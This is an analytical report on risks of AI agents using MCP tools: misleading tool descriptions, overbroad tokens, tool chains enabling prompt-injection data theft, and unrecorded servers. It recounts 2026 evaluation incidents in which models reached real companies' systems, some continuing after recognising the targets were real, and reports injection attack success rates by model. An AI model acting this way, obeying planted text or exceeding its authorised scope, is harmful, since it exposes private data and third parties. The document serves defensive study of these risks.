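Descriptions that exaggerate a tool's abilities can also mislead the owner. If a backup tool claims to copy every folder but copies only one, the owner may cancel the backup service he already pays for. He could then lose his files, even though the agent can do less than he believes. Many simple exaggerations matter less, such as a search tool that lacks one of its advertised filters, and an operator short of time can check those last.

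Overclaiming may also bring a tool more calls than it deserves, since the model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions.

### Descriptions that are merely poor

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording affects that choice. They assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, and rewrote one server's descriptions in each group to be accurate, clear and complete. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could influence the model. Across 1,000 requests, the model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

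The rewritten descriptions were truthful, so the experiment doesn't measure how well false ones would do. But the model could not see the code, so it would have had little basis for telling a confident false description from a true one. The experiment tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may choose differently.

Most of the work is a survey of 10,831 public MCP servers as they stood in March 2025. Wang and colleagues extracted the tools' descriptions and code, had GPT-4o mini list the problems in each pair, and sorted these into 18 kinds of "smell", a programmers' word for a sign of probable trouble. The most common was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, or about 73% of the servers. This matters once an agent has two servers that share a tool name. In 3,449 cases, the description gave an input the wrong meaning, which could cause errors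 like the one in Angie Jones's refund example, where the tool treated an amount in cents as dollars. In 3,093 cases, the description did not explain what the tool returns.

Some of the smells overlap with the Fudan categories. Wang and colleagues count 931 cases of undeclared behaviour, 773 of missing side effects and 572 of behaviour that the description mentions but the code lacks. Omissions therefore outnumber overclaims, although the Fudan group's most common subtype would suggest the opposite. This difference does not show which fault is more common, because the two studies used different samples, models and definitions, and the survey gives no error rate for its labels. It is still evidence against assuming that developers mainly exaggerate.

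In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined fewer tools but graded their descriptions more carefully. They collected 856 tool entries from 103 servers by sending each server a `tools/list` request. Three models then scored every description from 1 to 5 on six points, including its purpose, its limitations and its examples. An average score below 3 on any point counted as a smell. By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one smell, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

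The 97.1% figure is partly due to a demanding standard, since a description that is good in every other way fails if it lacks an example. The 56% figure is more worrying, because an operator who reads the same text may not learn what the tool is for. These problems appeared in both the 23 sampled servers that companies such as GitHub and PayPal maintain and the 80 that volunteers run.

When Hasan and colleagues had a model fill in the missing parts of tool descriptions, agents completed more tasks, with a median gain of 5.85 percentage points. But the agents also took about 67% more steps, and in roughly one case in six they did worse than before. This helps explain why developers who want fast, cheap agents might keep descriptions short, even if operators would like to know more. Hasan and colleagues also never looked at the code, so a description could get their top score and still be false.

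### Closed servers and other languages

The Fudan count covers only servers written in Python. Wang and colleagues also include JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C# and Kotlin, but their method may miss tools in less common languages. Operators can learn little from either study about companies' own private servers. These may be better documented than public ones, because the developer and the user work for the same company, or worse, because nobody expects outsiders to read the documentation.

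Many of the servers in the public collections may also not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes a random sample of 400 JavaScript packages from a registry census of 24,135 servers. Only 195 of the sampled packages ran. In that sample, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set, so researchers who choose well-known servers can overestimate how often tools in general are annotated. The Fudan group read code without running it, so it may have counted tools that no agent could call. Nobody knows how often tool descriptions misstate the code on the servers that operators use.

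Closed remote servers are the largest gap, because outsiders have no code to compare with the descriptions. Hasan and colleagues' method works on such servers, but it collects only what the vendor has written. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests servers' behaviour over the internet for ten categories of security weakness, but it does not check each tool against its description. The boiler firm's file server is closed, so DCIChecker could not have caught its change to permanent deletion.

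## How do agents get more access than operators intended?

Even if a programmer checked the descriptions of all 19 of the boiler firm's tools against their code and corrected every error, the operator could still be wrong about what the tools can access. An accurate description of a tool that reads files would not state which files it can read, because that depends on the login the server uses. What a more open-ended tool, such as a command line, can access also depends on the machine and network it runs on.

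### What a credential opens

When a tool fetches a file from an online service, the tool's server sends the service a request with a credential, usually a token. A token is a string of characters that the service accepts in place of a password. The service checks whether the token allows access to the file, but it never receives the tool's description. If the token allows access to payroll records, the service will return them even if the operator meant the tool to read only manuals.

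The boiler firm's owner took the file server's token from his own account, so the token gives access to whatever he can open. If his solicitor gives him access next month to a folder about a customer dispute, the agent will be able to read it too, even though nobody has changed the agent, its tools or its settings.

A local server may not need a token. The host starts it as an ordinary program on the user's machine, and an operating system normally lets a program do whatever the person who started it can do. If the clerk installs a server to tidy her downloads folder, that server can usually open every document she can. Its code may restrict it to that folder, but she has to trust the code because her computer does not enforce the limit.

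MCP did little to narrow access when the NSA reviewed it in May 2026. Many companies control access by role, so that a clerk can read a record but only a manager can delete it. MCP gave clients and servers no way to exchange such permissions when they connected. Many implementations did not check who was calling, and those that did often did not distinguish between reading, creating, changing and deleting. The core specification also did not require tokens to expire, so a token issued for a one-week trial might still work a year later.

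### The GitHub server

GitHub stores code in project folders called repositories, which can be public or private. A programmer might maintain a free calendar program in a public repository and work on her employer's unreleased billing software in a private one. She connects the MCP server for GitHub to get help with bug reports about the calendar. The host shows a prompt to let the server access her GitHub account, and she approves it.

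She was thinking of the calendar when she agreed. But this server has the blanket access that the NSA describes, and her permission is not limited to particular repositories or operations.

Suppose one tool reads a file from a repository, another writes a file to one, and each takes the repository's name as an input. Both descriptions can be accurate without mentioning the repository that holds the billing software, which the server's developer has never heard of. The agent can still enter that repository's name, and the token will give it access. The NSA reports that the lack of finer controls let malicious or compromised tools read sensitive content in private repositories and publish it in public ones through a simple tool chain, without the user's awareness or intent.

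The programmer did not know which repositories her consent covered. She could have worked out that it covered every repository she can open herself, but the host asked her about an account, and few people think of an account as a list of everything in it. The server's read-only mode would have kept its tools from publishing anything, but they could still have read the billing software.

None of this requires the model to misbehave. The token gives the agent access to the private repository even if the model never looks there. A careful model makes it less likely that anyone will use that access, but the access remains until somebody replaces the token with one that has fewer permissions.

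Programmers can reasonably prefer broad tokens. With a narrow token, a programmer who works in thirty repositories would have to choose the right ones for each task and change the list whenever her work changed. If she left one out, the agent would fail halfway through a job. A broad token avoids this, but it also gives the agent access to repositories that have nothing to do with its work.

This drawback is most serious when a tool can destroy something. To delete a live database, as in the cases Stein cites, an agent needs a login that permits the deletion and a tool that can carry it out. The boiler firm's agent has the equivalent of both, because the owner's token lets the file server's delete tool remove the payroll records as well as outdated manuals.

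### Tools with no fixed list of effects

A narrower token works well for a tool that deals with one system, but some tools are not limited to one. Suppose the owner adds a tool called `run_command`, with the description "Runs a command on this computer" and a single text input. This tool would pass the Fudan group's test for inconsistencies because its code does what the description claims. The owner still learns almost nothing from the description about what the tool can do, since a command can list a folder, install a program or erase a disk.

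A browser tool is just as open-ended. Suppose an agent uses the browser on the clerk's machine, where she is still signed in to the firm's bank. She asks whether a customer has paid, and the agent opens the bank's website and reads the account. This is a sensible way to answer her question, and it breaks no instruction. But the owner believed the agent could not see the firm's bank account, because none of its tool descriptions mentions a bank.

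An agent that can run code can write a program to replace a tool it lacks. Removing such an agent's mail tool may not stop it from sending mail if its machine has a network connection and a working mail login.

### Stein's study of 177,436 tools

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured how common such tools have become. Stein collected MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a server registry, and removed duplicates and servers without GitHub stars. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were not MCP servers, and kept only servers that clearly defined their tools. These last two steps reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, with 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

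The same model then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. The shares below cover the whole period.

| Type | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
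| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads overall, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. These companies' servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so the trend is not limited to hobbyists.

Early on, the growth came mainly from tools that work with a particular piece of software, and to a lesser extent from tools that run code. Later, tools that control a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the downloads. Examples include Microsoft's Playwright server, which browses the web, and tools that operate a phone remotely.

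Stein also separated narrow tools, which work in a constrained setting such as one company's service, from general-purpose ones. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved tools that can act. General-purpose servers stayed near 21% of published servers, so the increase came from people installing them more often, not from developers publishing proportionally more of them.

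General-purpose tools are popular because one browser tool can replace dozens of narrow ones and also works on websites for which nobody has written a server. But they are harder to control. Stein notes that a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear use and a clear risk, whereas a browser can download a file the user needs or malware. Coding agents such as Claude Code let users allow or block a narrow tool by name but ask them to review riskier uses of general-purpose tools. That review becomes laborious when the agent does most of its work through a browser.

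### What the download figures measure

The rise from 27% to 65% describes installations, not actions that agents took. Stein counted downloads from two public collections of software packages, NPM and PyPI, and could match only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, to them. The count leaves out remote servers, which nobody needs to download, copies that a company keeps internally, and ready-made connections inside chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers try out, and these may differ from the tools in routine production use.

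The starting figure is also less certain than the final one. Downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so a few popular servers could have shifted the early percentages substantially.

The study also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If the boiler firm's file server were in the data, each installation would count as five uses of perception tools and three of action tools, even if the agent only read manuals. The 65% figure therefore does not mean that 65% of agents' calls change something.

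For an operator who wants to know what an agent could do, tool installations are arguably a better measure than tool calls, because a delete tool that the agent has never called is as available to it as one it calls every hour.

The model classified tools as perception, reasoning or action more reliably than it classified servers as narrow or general-purpose. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time. When six experts checked the server labels, agreement was 72%. The rise in action tools is therefore better supported than the smaller rise in general-purpose ones.

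Public data like this will become less informative if general-purpose tools keep spreading. A download of Playwright shows that somebody gave an agent a browser, but not whether the agent uses it to test a website or file a tax return. Stein adds that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed. Agents already help write many published tools. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

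Operators have the same difficulty with their own agents, but they can at least find out which account a command line runs under, which machine it runs on, and which networks that machine can reach.

### Tests that were not offline

In 2026, four AI developers disclosed that models under test had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. In one common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. It needs powerful general-purpose tools for this, so the operators (the developer and any outside testing firm) rely on the environment to keep it away from real companies.

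Irregular is a testing firm that provides environments for cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's instructions for several of these evaluations described a simulation without internet access. But the machines had a live connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about, and Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

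The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed until July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed either.

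The name of a simulated target contributed to the problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers gave the target in one exercise a name they believed to be fictional. It matched a real web domain, which they had missed because it was not widely known. The instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed there. In a handful of runs, they went to the real site.

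Several developers had used the same exercise. OpenAI (2026) said that its models were also told they were offline, and that one of them entered a real website. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported a similar disclosure from Meta. Meta blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular (CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Google's case became public only in September, when the company confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three company systems in May (The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*).

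| Developer | Real organisations or sites entered | How the developer found out | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Checked its own records, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 1 | Irregular told it, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Irregular told it | Early August |
| Google | 3 | Irregular told it, late July | September |

Adding up the second column would overstate the number of victims, because models from more than one developer entered the same site. The Record noted that Irregular's account does not give the total number of incidents.

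Some details rest on weaker evidence than the developers' statements. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had made changes to the company's internal systems. Meta promised a full explanation once it had gathered the facts, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*.

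ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, with Gemini stopping in each instance. That explains how the model behaved once it was inside a real system, but not why a test that was supposed to be isolated had an internet connection, which is what other operators could have learned from.

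### Why nobody noticed the connection

The testers did not know whether the machine could reach the internet. Anthropic blames both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. Such a misunderstanding is easy to imagine, because Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, so tests with and without a connection were both normal. A model that never tried to leave the test environment would have behaved the same way in either.

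The records contained evidence of the incidents, but it was hard to find. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking exercise are also full of attacks that the testers asked for. A program that flags suspicious activity will flag most of the exercise, so it does little to help find the one attack on a real company.

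OpenAI reports that in a July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test machines to the internet so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. The institute found 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

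The institute knew what its agents could reach but had not given them clear rules for using that access. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The incidents in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for much longer, some for about three months. Testers who know about a connection have more reason to watch it, although the two organisations' monitoring probably differed in other ways.

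Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check outside vendors more strictly. Irregular disabled the affected exercise and plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers. It also wants to recheck fictional names before every run, since somebody can register a matching domain at any time. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stop conditions with outside testers. In TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google's Heather Adkins says the company worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes.

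### Was it the access or the model?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. This view is reasonable because Claude was instructed to attack and told that everything around it was simulated, and such exercises normally include realistic details. A human tester with the same briefing might also have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise.

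But this argument does not cover everything the models did. Claude Opus 4.7 entered one organisation's systems in four runs. It eventually recognised in each run that the systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that one of its planned actions would be a real attack on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. ETV Bharat contrasts Gemini, which stopped, with Claude, which did not, but Anthropic's own account is more mixed.

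The developers have an interest in how the public interprets these events, and their accounts of what the models believed are based largely on records that outsiders have not seen. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts.

Both the internet connection and the model's behavior contributed to the damage. Without the connection, even the model that ignored the warning signs would probably not have reached anyone, although the Hugging Face case shows that a capable model can sometimes break out of a closed environment. With the connection on, a better-behaved model would have done less damage, but still some. Anthropic's research model was already inside a real company's system by the time it stopped.

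The incidents are poor evidence that an ordinary support agent will break into other companies. Unlike the agents in the tests, it is not instructed to attack anything. The tests also ran without safeguards that, according to Anthropic, would have blocked this behaviour in its public models.

Operators can be wrong about what an agent's machine can reach. A leading AI developer and a specialised security firm believed for months that a machine was offline when it was not. The owner of a boiler firm is no more likely to know what his office computer can reach. Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The owner could start with a simpler check, which is to try opening an outside website from the agent's machine, using the agent's own account. If the page loads, the machine is online, but a failure rules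 out only that one route.

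## What can tools do together that none can do alone?

The boiler firm's owner could find all three servers, read the code of all 19 tools and list every folder his token gives access to, and still be surprised by the leaked price list. One tool read a ticket, another read a file and a third sent a message, and he would find nothing wrong with any of them on its own.

### How text crosses from one server to another

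Croce and South (2025) point out in *Trivial Trojans* that data passes between an agent's MCP servers only through the client. When the support agent fetches the price list, the host adds the file's text to the conversation, and the model can copy any part of it into its next call. The mail server receives that text as an ordinary message, with nothing to show that it came from the file server. MCP's separation of the servers therefore does not stop the model from moving data between them.

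Most tools accept text and return text, so almost any tool's output can be used as input to almost any other. The support agent's 19 tools form 19 × 18 = 342 ordered pairs. Most of these pairs are useless or harmless, but nobody considered them one by one. When the clerk added the mail server's five tools to the existing 14, she created 140 new pairs between the mail tools and the others. She was thinking of one of them, reading a ticket and then mailing a reply.

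Croce and South demonstrated the problem by adding fewer than 25 lines of code to a weather server from MCP's official examples. They connected it to a host that also had a working server for Monzo, a British bank. When the user asked for a forecast, the agent looked up the account balance and passed it to the weather server, which posted it to a public website. The bank's server worked as intended. The host asked for approval before every call, and one of the researchers, acting as the user, accepted each time. The demonstration shows that data can leak this way, but not whether many users would approve the calls.

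### Combinations that nobody planned

Somebody wanted the data in that demonstration, but an agent can also combine tools harmfully while doing exactly what an innocent user asked, as the support agent did when a customer requested a price list.

In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents pass private facts to tools that do not need them. For each of 2,150 tasks, they drew up a table $\mathcal{A}$, in which $\mathcal{A}_{j,i} = 1$ if tool $i$ needs private fact $j$ for its purpose and 0 otherwise. For example, a patient's symptom belongs in the clinical record but not in the payment. Agents carried out the tasks on mock business systems that logged everything they received, and the researchers compared the logs with the tables. None of the tasks involved an attacker.

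The nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for task success on the 1,150 tasks, which the researchers wrote from scratch. They were much worse at withholding private facts that weren't needed. When they had an opportunity to include such a fact, they did so about 51% of the time in tickets and about 35% of the time in handoffs to another team. The facts often leaked through free-text fields, and the boiler firm's ticket server has such a field in its tool for adding internal notes.

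The agents never saw the table, so they had to guess what each tool needed. An office worker without instructions might also write too much in a ticket. But most operators have no such table either, so the test is probably closer to their situation than one where the agent is given the rules.

An agent can combine the outputs of several tools to infer a sensitive fact that none of them contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant preparing an expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It infers that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in a report that goes to the user's manager.

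Qiao and colleagues define the risk precisely. Let $I$ be the user's request, $O$ the set of results from the tools, and $S$ a sensitive conclusion that the task does not require. The symbol $\vdash$ means that the evidence supports the conclusion with high confidence, which the researchers decided with a fixed rubric. The risk is present when

$$(I, \{o_i\}) \nvdash S \ \text{ for every single } o_i \in O, \quad \text{but} \quad (I, M) \vdash S \ \text{ for some } M \subseteq O \text{ with } |M| \geq 2.$$

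An operator who checks each tool separately will pass all of them, because each result alone satisfies the condition on the left.

The researchers wrote 1,000 tasks on this pattern, each with six tools to choose from. On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Every result that a model needed for the task also contained one fragment of the secret, so a model that did the task properly always had all the fragments. The test measures what models do once they have them, and the researchers state that it does not estimate how often this situation arises in practice.

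### The confused deputy

An outsider can also cause a harmful combination on purpose. This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system folder, which held its statistics and the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

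The customer didn't need permission to change the billing file, because the compiler had that permission. Hardy explains that the compiler drew authority from both the person who ran it and the company that had installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using. His remedy was to give the program a reference that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. He called this reference a capability, a narrower sense of the word than in "capability surface".

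Hardy also asked when the compiler had become unsafe. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the company added the extra permission. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The clerk had the same problem when she added the mail server, which made the file server's reading tools more dangerous even though she had changed nothing about the file server.

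The support agent works for the clerk, uses the owner's token and reads what customers write. It is easier to confuse than a compiler because a language model may treat text in a ticket as an instruction, whereas a compiler would only treat a customer's input as a file name. The outsider needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, not an account with the firm or access to the agent.

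### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who named this kind of manipulation "prompt injection", described the dangerous mixture of tools in a June 2025 blog post. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he lists three ingredients:

- access to private data;
- exposure to content that an outsider may have written;
- a way to send data out.

An agent whose tools let it read text from outsiders, access private data and send data out can follow an outsider's instruction to collect private data and send it to them. This particular theft fails if the agent lacks any one of those three abilities.

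These are ordinary features of useful software. An inbox contains both private data and text from outsiders, since anyone can write to it. The ways data can leave are harder to spot than a tool called `send_email`. According to Willison, any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if the request only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

Willison had collected dozens of reports of this problem in commercial products. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They could do this because they controlled the whole product, but no vendor controls the mix of servers on a clerk's computer.

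### Counting the support agent's leak routes

An operator can count an agent's three-step leak routes by sorting its tools into Willison's three groups and multiplying the group sizes. Each route uses a tool that reads outside text, then one that reads private files, then one that sends data out of the firm.

| Servers connected | Read outside text | Read private files | Send data out | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
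| Ticket and file | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 × 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Ticket, file and mail | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 |
| Ticket, file, mail and web | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 |

The top row shows the agent the owner believes he has, so he would count no routes, but there are actually 30.

The bottom row adds a web server with four tools. Two read web pages, and one of those can also send data out, so it belongs in two groups. The other two do neither. The new server adds 45 routes, more than the three existing servers had together, because each new tool combines with all the old ones. Five of the 75 routes use the same web tool at both ends.

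The count depends on how someone sorted the tools, which takes judgement and usually relies on descriptions that may be wrong. For example, customers' complaints contain addresses and phone numbers, so the three ticket tools arguably read private data too. Counting them in both groups gives 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 routes instead of 30. The count also assumes that the model can pass text from any tool to the next. It includes only leaks of this one shape, so it omits longer chains, chains that delete files, and leaks that need no outside text. The agent with three servers has 5 × 2 = 10 leaks of that last kind, one for each pair of a reading tool and a sending tool.

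The count includes every possible route, however unlikely, and a route that can reach only a boiler manual counts the same as one that reaches payroll. Having 75 routes rather than 30 therefore does not mean that a firm is two and a half times as likely to lose data. The count is most useful for showing whether any routes exist and how many a new server would add.

### How many public servers can supply a step

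In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for these three groups of tools across 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools. They took the servers from two marketplaces and a list on GitHub, and kept only those that a single command could install and start.

A language model first read the entries of all the tools on a server and marked those that seemed able to read outside text, read private data or send data out. Three reviewers checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This produced 5,666 candidates, or 46% of all tools. The researchers then tried the candidates in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, planting fake secrets where they could. A tool passed if the logs showed that it had done what it was labeled as able to do.

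| | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 12,230 | 1,360 |
| Confirmed for at least one step | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| Can read outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Can read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Can send data out | 190 | 96 |
| Can do all three | 2 | 2 |

The lower rows overlap, since some tools and servers can supply more than one step.

The 8.7% is best read as a minimum, because a dangerous tool that never ran could not pass the test. About 30% of the servers required a hard-to-get account with an outside service, and others needed complicated software or did not run reliably. The true share is probably between 8.7% and 46%.

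The reviewers saw the model's reasoning before giving their own verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The prompts in the second stage also named the tool to use, so a pass shows that the tool works but not that a model would choose it.

Only two servers could supply a whole route alone, so for nearly all operators the danger depends on which servers they combine. The census figures allow a rough calculation that Zhao and colleagues do not make. An agent with three servers drawn at random from the collection would have all three ingredients about 1% of the time, and an agent with ten servers about 21% of the time. Real agents are likely to have all three more often, because people choose servers that do different jobs, such as one for mail, one for files and one for the web.

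### What the researchers demonstrated in working agents

Zhao and colleagues built ten complete routes from popular servers and ran each one ten times in Cursor. Nine routes joined tools from different servers at random, and one used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. In each run, a simulated user made a routine request that led the agent to read text that the researchers had prepared. The researchers then checked whether private data had arrived at an address they controlled.

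Nine of the ten routes worked at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most reliable route, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent a message through Gmail, worked in eight of its ten runs. The route that never worked ended in a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that models are harder to lead through a sequence of unrelated tools, which is another reason a count of routes overstates the danger.

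These conditions favoured the attacker. The agent always met the prepared text, because the user's request led straight to it, and the researchers had switched Cursor to auto-run. Many people do work that way. According to Anthropic figures cited by Zhao and colleagues, about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically.

The researchers demonstrated ten of the routes that the 1,062 tools could form. It is reasonable to infer that the other tools would combine in the same way, but the researchers did not demonstrate this. They also describe how an outsider might get an agent to run commands or change files on the user's machine, but leave this for future work. They attacked only their own set-up, so the study does not show how often anyone attacks real users this way.

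### Would a better model be enough?

Zhao and colleagues tried the Gmail route with several models in five hosts, using three styles of prepared text. Some models were very hard to mislead, which supports the view that the problem will fade as models improve.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
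| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 |

The two models that resisted every time were among the newest tested, and their successors may do better, which matters to an operator who can choose the model. But the result covers only one route and three fixed styles of text, and a determined outsider would rewrite the text after each failure. The outcome can also depend on the host. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 9 times out of 15 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 3 times out of 60 in the other four hosts.

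Willison is also suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent the boiler firm 20 tickets would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even a model that never obeyed planted instructions could have sent out the price list, because the customer asked an honest question and the agent simply answered it. To hold the list back, the model would have had to know that the list was internal, which may not be written anywhere in the file. The agents tested by Hu and colleagues and the models tested by Qiao and colleagues had the same difficulty. Four of the models in Qiao and colleagues' test disclosed the sensitive conclusion 81.4% of the time even when the researchers let them reason before answering.

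Models can improve here too. Qiao and colleagues gave each model a combined score out of 100 for completing tasks and keeping the secret, and the average was 20.4. Adding a privacy instruction to the prompt raised the score by about 3.4 points. On a separate set of tasks, special training raised it by 16.2 points, while instructions alone raised it by 5.0. This training teaches a model what people generally consider private, but it cannot teach the model which of the boiler firm's price lists customers may see.

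### An earlier case from home automation

Before AI agents existed, people were already connecting services without foreseeing the results. IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", lets users write rules called recipes, in which an event in one service triggers an action in another. Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined 19,323 published recipes in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017). They labelled each event and action by who could learn of it and who could cause it. They classed a recipe as potentially unsafe if it passed private information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source control something more trusted.

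By this test, 9,637 recipes (49.9%) were potentially unsafe. The share fell to 37.0% when the researchers counted only recipes that broke a rule under every plausible labelling. One recipe could also trigger another. When someone tagged the user in a Facebook photo, one recipe saved the photo to an album on the user's phone, and another published every new photo in that album on Flickr. Together they let other people on Facebook post pictures to the user's public Flickr page, which the user would not have learned from either recipe's description.

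The follow-up study was more reassuring. In *How Risky Are Real Users’ IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected 732 rules that 28 people had installed. The automatic test flagged about 57% of them. When the researchers considered what each rule was for, they found that just over 3% of all the rules could cause harm by leaking information, and that 8.6% carried a serious risk of letting someone else take control. They also found that many rules monitored relatives, friends and neighbours who might not know about it, a problem the labels had missed.

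The sample was small, and the participants came from home-automation forums, so they may have been more careful than most users. Still, the gap between 57% and these much lower figures is a good reason not to assume that every route in a count is likely to cause a leak.

In simulated sets of 30 IFTTT recipes, Surbatovich and colleagues found only one or two chains on average, nearly all of them two recipes long. These low figures may not carry over to agents, because an IFTTT user chooses each connection in advance and the rule then does the same thing every time. The support agent's 19 tools form 342 ordered pairs, and which ones it uses on a given day depends partly on what customers write.

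## Why do operators lose track of their agents and servers?

The clerk who connected the boiler firm's mail server needed no budget or approval, and the owner still does not know about it. Larger companies have security departments to notice such connections, but their inventories have gaps too.

### How a server gets in without a record

An employee can add a server with a few lines in a configuration file, often named `mcp.json`, on her own machine. The blog post *Your Team Already Installed Shadow MCP* (nate, 2026) describes one developer's file that held plain-text tokens for GitHub, the project tracker Linear and the note-taking service Notion. The post is on the site of Zuplo, which sells MCP gateways, programs that relay calls between agents and servers. nate doesn't consider the developer careless, because the set-up guides for such servers tell readers to paste a token into the file.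 If a token leaks, the firm has to search every file for copies, or replace the token and cut off everyone who shares it.

Software suites can add connections without anyone editing a file. Microsoft publishes connectors that let Copilot, its AI assistant, fetch data through MCP. In *Going Deeper*, a blog post about Microsoft's administration tools, Trent (2026) explains that these connectors are on unless an administrator disables them or limits them to certain groups. An organisation can therefore have many connections that nobody there chose.

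An agent can also arrive inside a product the firm already owns. Suppose the vendor of the boiler firm's scheduling program adds an AI assistant in an update. The assistant can use the program's existing access to the calendar and the customer list, so the owner sees no new login or invoice. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ofer Klein, chief executive of the security company Reco, who warns that embedded agents can act through permissions users gave earlier and do things that no owner approved.

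Agents can add to the problem themselves. An agent that runs commands can install packages, start MCP servers and schedule scripts. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model how the number of unapproved items $X_t$ (scripts, servers and automations) changes from one month to the next:

$$X_{t+1} = (1 - \delta + \sigma\phi)\,X_t + \rho A_t$$

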